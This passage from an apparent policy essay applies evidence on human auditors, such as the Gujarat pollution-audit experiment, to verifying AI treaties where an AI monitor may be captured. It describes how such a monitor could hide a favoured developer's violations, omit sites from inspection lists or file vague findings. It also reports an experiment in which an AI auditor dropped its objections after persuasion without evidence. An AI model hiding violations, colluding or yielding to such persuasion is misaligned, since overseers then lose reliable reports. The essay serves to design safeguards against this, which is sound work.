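The most useful rules make overseers less dependent on what the monitor chooses to report. Economists have tested several of these rules on human auditors, with good results.

### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required many polluting plants to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant used to choose and pay its own auditor, so lenient auditors could expect more work. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement with the state's pollution regulator. They took 473 plants and randomly placed about half of them under new rules for two years:

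- The researchers picked each plant's auditor at random, and the plant had to accept the choice.
- A common pool paid the auditors a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees (about $900). Plants under the old rules paid about 24,000 rupees on average, often too little to cover the cost of taking the readings.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. Duflo and colleagues call these repeats back-checks.
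- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles, but back-checks found that 59% did. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as compliant. The new rules cut that figure by 23 percentage points, or about 80%.

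Plants also polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. The reduction came almost entirely from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limits hardly changed. The regulator rarely closed a plant or cut off its power for a small excess, so only the worst polluters had much reason to fear an accurate report. In 2015 the regulator adopted random assignment of auditors across the state, according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study from the researchers' own network. Software now picks the auditors, so neither plants nor officials can choose them.

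Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once and reported more violations at the plants with the new rules. Their leniency evidently came from the old rules, not from a lasting attachment to particular plants. A captured monitor would have such an attachment, and Birch doesn't pay the monitor, so paying it from a common pool wouldn't change its motives. Back-checks could still expose it, because they cover plants that the auditor has declared clean. Duflo and colleagues tested the changes as a package, so it is unclear how much the back-checks achieved alone. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus was responsible for some of the effect.

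The audit form also helped, because auditors had to enter a reading for each pollutant. To hide an excess, they had to write down a false number that a back-check could contradict. Overseers could similarly require the monitor to file a finding on every developer each quarter, including those it considers compliant. This would take little extra work and would protect the reporting step, since the monitor would have to lie about Birch instead of leaving it out. But the monitor could still write that the evidence was inconclusive. Gujarat had a similar gap, as about 30% of plants submitted no audit report in a given year, and there were signs that under the old rules these included some of the dirtiest.

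### When is an outside auditor worth paying for?

*Collusion in Hierarchical Agency* (Kofman and Lawarree, 1993) models a company whose shareholders rely on auditors to check a manager. The shareholders can use a free internal auditor, who may collude with the manager, or pay an external auditor, who never colludes. In this model, the best contract may include random external audits.

Suppose hiding a violation is worth $10 million to the manager and the internal auditor together, and there is a 20% chance of an external audit that would expose them. They have an 80% chance of keeping the $10 million, which is worth $8 million on average. They do better by being honest if exposure would cost them more than $40 million, because a 20% chance of losing $40 million is an average loss of $8 million.

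In the model, a manager facing harsher punishment will offer a larger bribe to avoid it, which makes collusion more expensive to prevent. Khalil and Lawarree (2006) found that when the auditor's independence is easy to compromise and nobody can commit to auditing in advance, even very stiff sanctions may not make the auditor worth having.

Harsher penalties would also increase what a captured monitor gains by hiding Birch's violation and reporting Alder's. If inspectors expose the monitor, it can't pay a fine, but it could lose its position and every later chance to protect Birch. That might deter a monitor that plans ahead, if outside checks are frequent enough.

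For a treaty body, the outside auditor would probably be a team of human inspectors. The model assumes that outside auditors never collude, but real inspectors may have favourites of their own or rely on an AI system that shares the monitor's bias.

### Inspection by chance

If the monitor decides where inspectors go, it can send them to Alder every year and never to Birch. A lottery takes that choice away, which protects the observation step.

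In the six-developer example, suppose inspectors have a 20% chance of examining each developer's records each year, regardless of what the monitor has reported, and find 90% of violations. Over five years, they have about a 43% chance of catching Birch or Cedar in a violation that the monitor hid. If the yearly chance of examination is 50%, the chance of catching one rises to 77%. One such discovery would justify planting test violations at both companies.

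Random inspection is much weaker when there are many places to look. If one of 1,000 data centres hosts a forbidden run and inspectors visit 50 at random, they have a 5% chance of choosing the right one. Overseers would therefore want to keep some inspections for specific suspicions, including those raised by people or other monitors.

Most random visits will find nothing, and each one exposes a developer's secrets to outsiders. States have accepted some intrusion of this kind. *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, by Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), cites the New START nuclear treaty between the United States and Russia, which allowed 18 on-site inspections a year.

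A random inspection can fail if the site knows about it in advance. Gujarat's auditors scheduled their visits, which gave plants time to switch on their pollution controls, whereas the back-checkers came unannounced. A lottery also can't select a site that isn't on the list, so a monitor that helps compile the list could still protect Birch by leaving out one of its data centres.

### Opening the raw evidence

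Overseers could let every party see the records the monitor sees. This would protect the analysis and reporting steps, because Alder's engineers could find Birch's undeclared run themselves.

Plan A, the proposed agreement between the United States and China, takes this idea very far. Its "total research transparency" would let any researcher see almost any other researcher's training code, designs and results, and run the same experiments. Model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and customer data would stay protected. The parties would look at one another's work and discuss banning whatever worried them.

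An employee of METR argues on the blog Planned Obsolescence that full transparency would help because outsiders wouldn't have to know beforehand what would turn out to matter, and competitors would have the expertise and the incentive to point out violations. When METR prepared a report on risks at several AI companies, it had to justify each question in advance by linking it to a particular risk, so it couldn't simply ask a company to describe its training process in detail. The companies could redact the information they had provided, and for months only a few people at METR could discuss it.

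In the same post, the author acknowledges that under this system companies would have to give up extremely valuable trade secrets and the United States would lose much of its lead over China. The author expects the world will most likely have to settle for a more limited system built on outside audits.

Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* argues that the concessions needed for a deal are too great. Access to American algorithms and time to catch up would attract China, but these are the concessions Washington is least likely to accept. A deal that preserved the American lead would look to Beijing like containment. Friedman also disputes that verification can remove the need for trust, because the parties would still have to trust the initial declarations of computing power, the monitoring hardware, the inspectors and the bodies that settle disputes.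 He notes that Plan A itself estimates a roughly 48% chance that the agreement would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years.

Friedman's objection is strong against total transparency, but a treaty could open power and network records without opening research. Those records would be enough to reveal an undeclared run like Birch's, though not to show what Birch was training its model to do.

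Open records can also go unread. If there are too many for people to examine, each party will use its own AI system to search them, and the parties with the weakest systems will learn the least. Alder would have a strong incentive to search Birch's records, but a small safety group might not have the means.

### Checks that need no AI judgement

A satellite image or an electricity meter can reveal a large data centre without the monitor's help. Wasil and colleagues describe ten verification methods, most of which people could carry out with little or no AI. They include infrared images of waste heat, customs records of chip shipments, visits to chip factories and payments to whistleblowers. These methods protect the observation step, and if the rule is simple enough, they can also replace much of the AI's analysis.

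*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes rules that would limit this harm. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. The agreement would ban training runs that used more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and require approval for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Inspectors would have continuing physical access to the chips. The United States and China could each verify compliance independently, so neither would have to accept the other's monitor.

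A monitor has little room to favour anyone when checking whether a building contains 16 chips or 16,000. But such simple rules would forbid some harmless work and permit dangerous work that stays under the limit, and the draft acknowledges that new methods of developing AI could make the limits less effective. It therefore also proposes restricting research itself, which would require inspectors to judge which research was dangerous. They would rely on interviews and whistleblowers, which is feasible partly because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills.

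Developers could also evade the physical checks. Wasil and colleagues suggest that a developer might put a data centre underground, pump its heat into a lake, or disguise its electricity use by building it inside a power station. Energy readings may reveal only large violations. Chips could report forbidden uses automatically, and Nvidia has already sold chips that detect when they are used to mine a cryptocurrency. But millions of existing AI chips have no such feature, and owners might tamper with new ones.

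Whistleblowers are particularly useful against a captured monitor because they may know about violations that no sensor records. In the United States, people who report securities fraud can receive 10–30% of the resulting penalties. A similar reward could persuade an engineer at Birch to report a run that the monitor had hidden.

### Several monitors for each developer

Using several monitors protects the analysis and reporting steps if the monitors don't share the same allies. Forethought warns that varied designs make it more likely that at least one is flawed. This also applies to monitors, but the danger depends on how overseers combine them.

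Suppose each monitor design has a 10% chance of being captured. With five independent designs, the chance that at least one is captured is about 41%. In Forethought's proposal, each space colony has one watchman, so a single flawed design could be disastrous. But if all five monitors read Birch's records and any one of them can trigger an inspection, a captured monitor can hide a violation only if the other four also miss it. The chance that all five are captured is one in 100,000. The evidence on collusion and shared biases suggests that real designs wouldn't be fully independent, so the true chance would be much higher.

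A captured monitor could still report Alder's violations accurately. This does much less harm if the other monitors report Birch's, because Alder's losses then don't give Birch an advantage. However, any monitor that can trigger an inspection can also waste inspectors' time, so someone has to track which monitors raise false alarms.

Five monitors cost about five times as much to run as one and give five sets of makers access to everyone's records. Random assignment, as in Gujarat, is cheaper. Suppose there are three monitors, and each ignores violations by a different pair of the six developers but catches 90% of everyone else's. If overseers draw lots each year to decide which monitor watches which developer, each developer is assigned the monitor that ignores its violations a third of the time, so on average 60% of its violations are caught. Enforcement is weaker than with an honest monitor,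 but on average it no longer favours any developer.

### A right to contest and a right to accuse

The decision step needs safeguards too, because overseers may assume that an accurate report settles the case. An ordinary right of reply would help Alder contest a fabricated report but not selective enforcement, since Alder did break the rule. Alder would also need the right to argue that others broke the rule without being punished, and enough access to evidence to show it.

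If Alder proved selective enforcement, the overseers wouldn't have to excuse Alder. They could investigate Birch and apply the same penalty to both. They could also postpone any permanent closure until they had checked a random sample of the other developers. They would have to suspend Alder's run while they heard the case, because its model might be dangerous.

Replies can also sway an AI decision-maker without adding evidence. *Who Audits the Auditors?*, from the blog Strange Loop Canon, describes a small experiment in which one AI system audited another's decisions. The auditor often noticed that evidence was missing, but sometimes changed its verdict to compliant after the other system replied with an explanation and no new evidence. Reminding the auditor to stay independent made this less common but did not eliminate it. If an AI hears appeals this way, a company with a very persuasive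 AI could benefit most. Overseers could have people hear the appeals, or allow a verdict to change only when there is new evidence or an explicit reason to drop the original objection.

If the monitor doesn't report a violation, there is no report to appeal against. Other developers could fill this gap if they had the right to demand an inspection of Birch. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, suspicion of a violation can similarly lead to an inspection at short notice. Companies might use such a right to harass competitors or learn their secrets, so the treaty body could limit each company to a few demands a year and charge it for inspections that find nothing.

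### Where a closed rival's chips go

In the six-developer example, Birch and Cedar hold an expected 76% of the chips after five years because the surviving developers divide the chips of every developer that is shut down. The treaty could at least forbid any transfer to the monitor's makers or to companies linked to them. It could also let the treaty body hold the chips or lend them to independent safety researchers.

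Keeping the chips idle would stop Birch and Cedar from growing, but it would waste expensive machines. It also wouldn't preserve the balance of power, since Birch and Cedar would still own 76% of the chips in use. And the treaty body couldn't easily stop Alder's engineers and customers from moving to Birch.

Temporary sanctions preserve more competition than permanent ones. If each report suspended a developer for one year instead of closing it for good, about 3.1 of the four rivals would be open at any time, compared with an expected 0.8 after five years of permanent closures. Suspensions would also reduce what the monitor gains from each selective report. But a one-year suspension may deter a rich company less, and it would be inadequate for a project likely to produce a dangerous model whenever it resumes.

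### Who chooses and pays the auditors in 2026?

AI companies began admitting more outside evaluators in the autumn of 2026. These evaluators check a company at its invitation, so they don't have a treaty monitor's power over rivals. But whoever chooses and pays them can influence what they report, as in Gujarat.

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving embedded evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to match this. On 29 September, six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, each agreeing to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the accord is voluntary and does not provide for a common government-appointed auditor or a single testing method.

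| Arrangement | Who chooses the auditor | Who pays |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gujarat, old rules | The plant | The plant |
| Gujarat, experiment | A lottery | A common pool |
| Anthropic and Accenture | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Anthropic's planned pilots with nonprofits | Anthropic, with the nonprofit's agreement | The nonprofit |
| White House accord | Each company | Unsettled in October |

The details of Anthropic's funding come from Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Accenture, a consulting firm, already runs a joint business group with Anthropic. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. Accenture's position is the closest to that of Gujarat's auditors under the old rules.

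In some respects, METR now faces clearly looser restrictions than those the METR employee described. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, six METR employees have company hardware and office space, and METR can publish its assessments without prior approval. Anthropic can require redactions only in limited areas, such as customer data and some details of model architecture.

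But Anthropic still decides which evaluators get access. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argued a month earlier that METR was too small, had close social ties to AI companies and would have only the authority that Anthropic let it keep. METR has disclosed such ties. Freedom to publish answers only part of this criticism, since an evaluator that hopes to keep its access may still avoid offending the company that grants it.

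OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but said the arrangement fell short of Altman's promise of employee-level access. In October the company had dismissed three employees, two of whom believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI said instead that they had broken its rules on sensitive information (Formosa Deportiva, *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, 2026). Whoever is right, evaluators will learn less if employees are afraid to talk to them.

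The White House has started to press the companies to carry out the accord. Its AI task force met the signatories and set a deadline for the external auditor, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, but the deadline doesn't change who makes the choice.

The six companies could copy the Gujarat approach by paying into a common fund and letting an independent body assign evaluators at random. There may be too few qualified evaluators for a real lottery, and they would need time to learn how each company works. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year in such cases. The body could also have a second evaluator repeat a random part of each assessment, which would require every company to admit someone it hadn't chosen.
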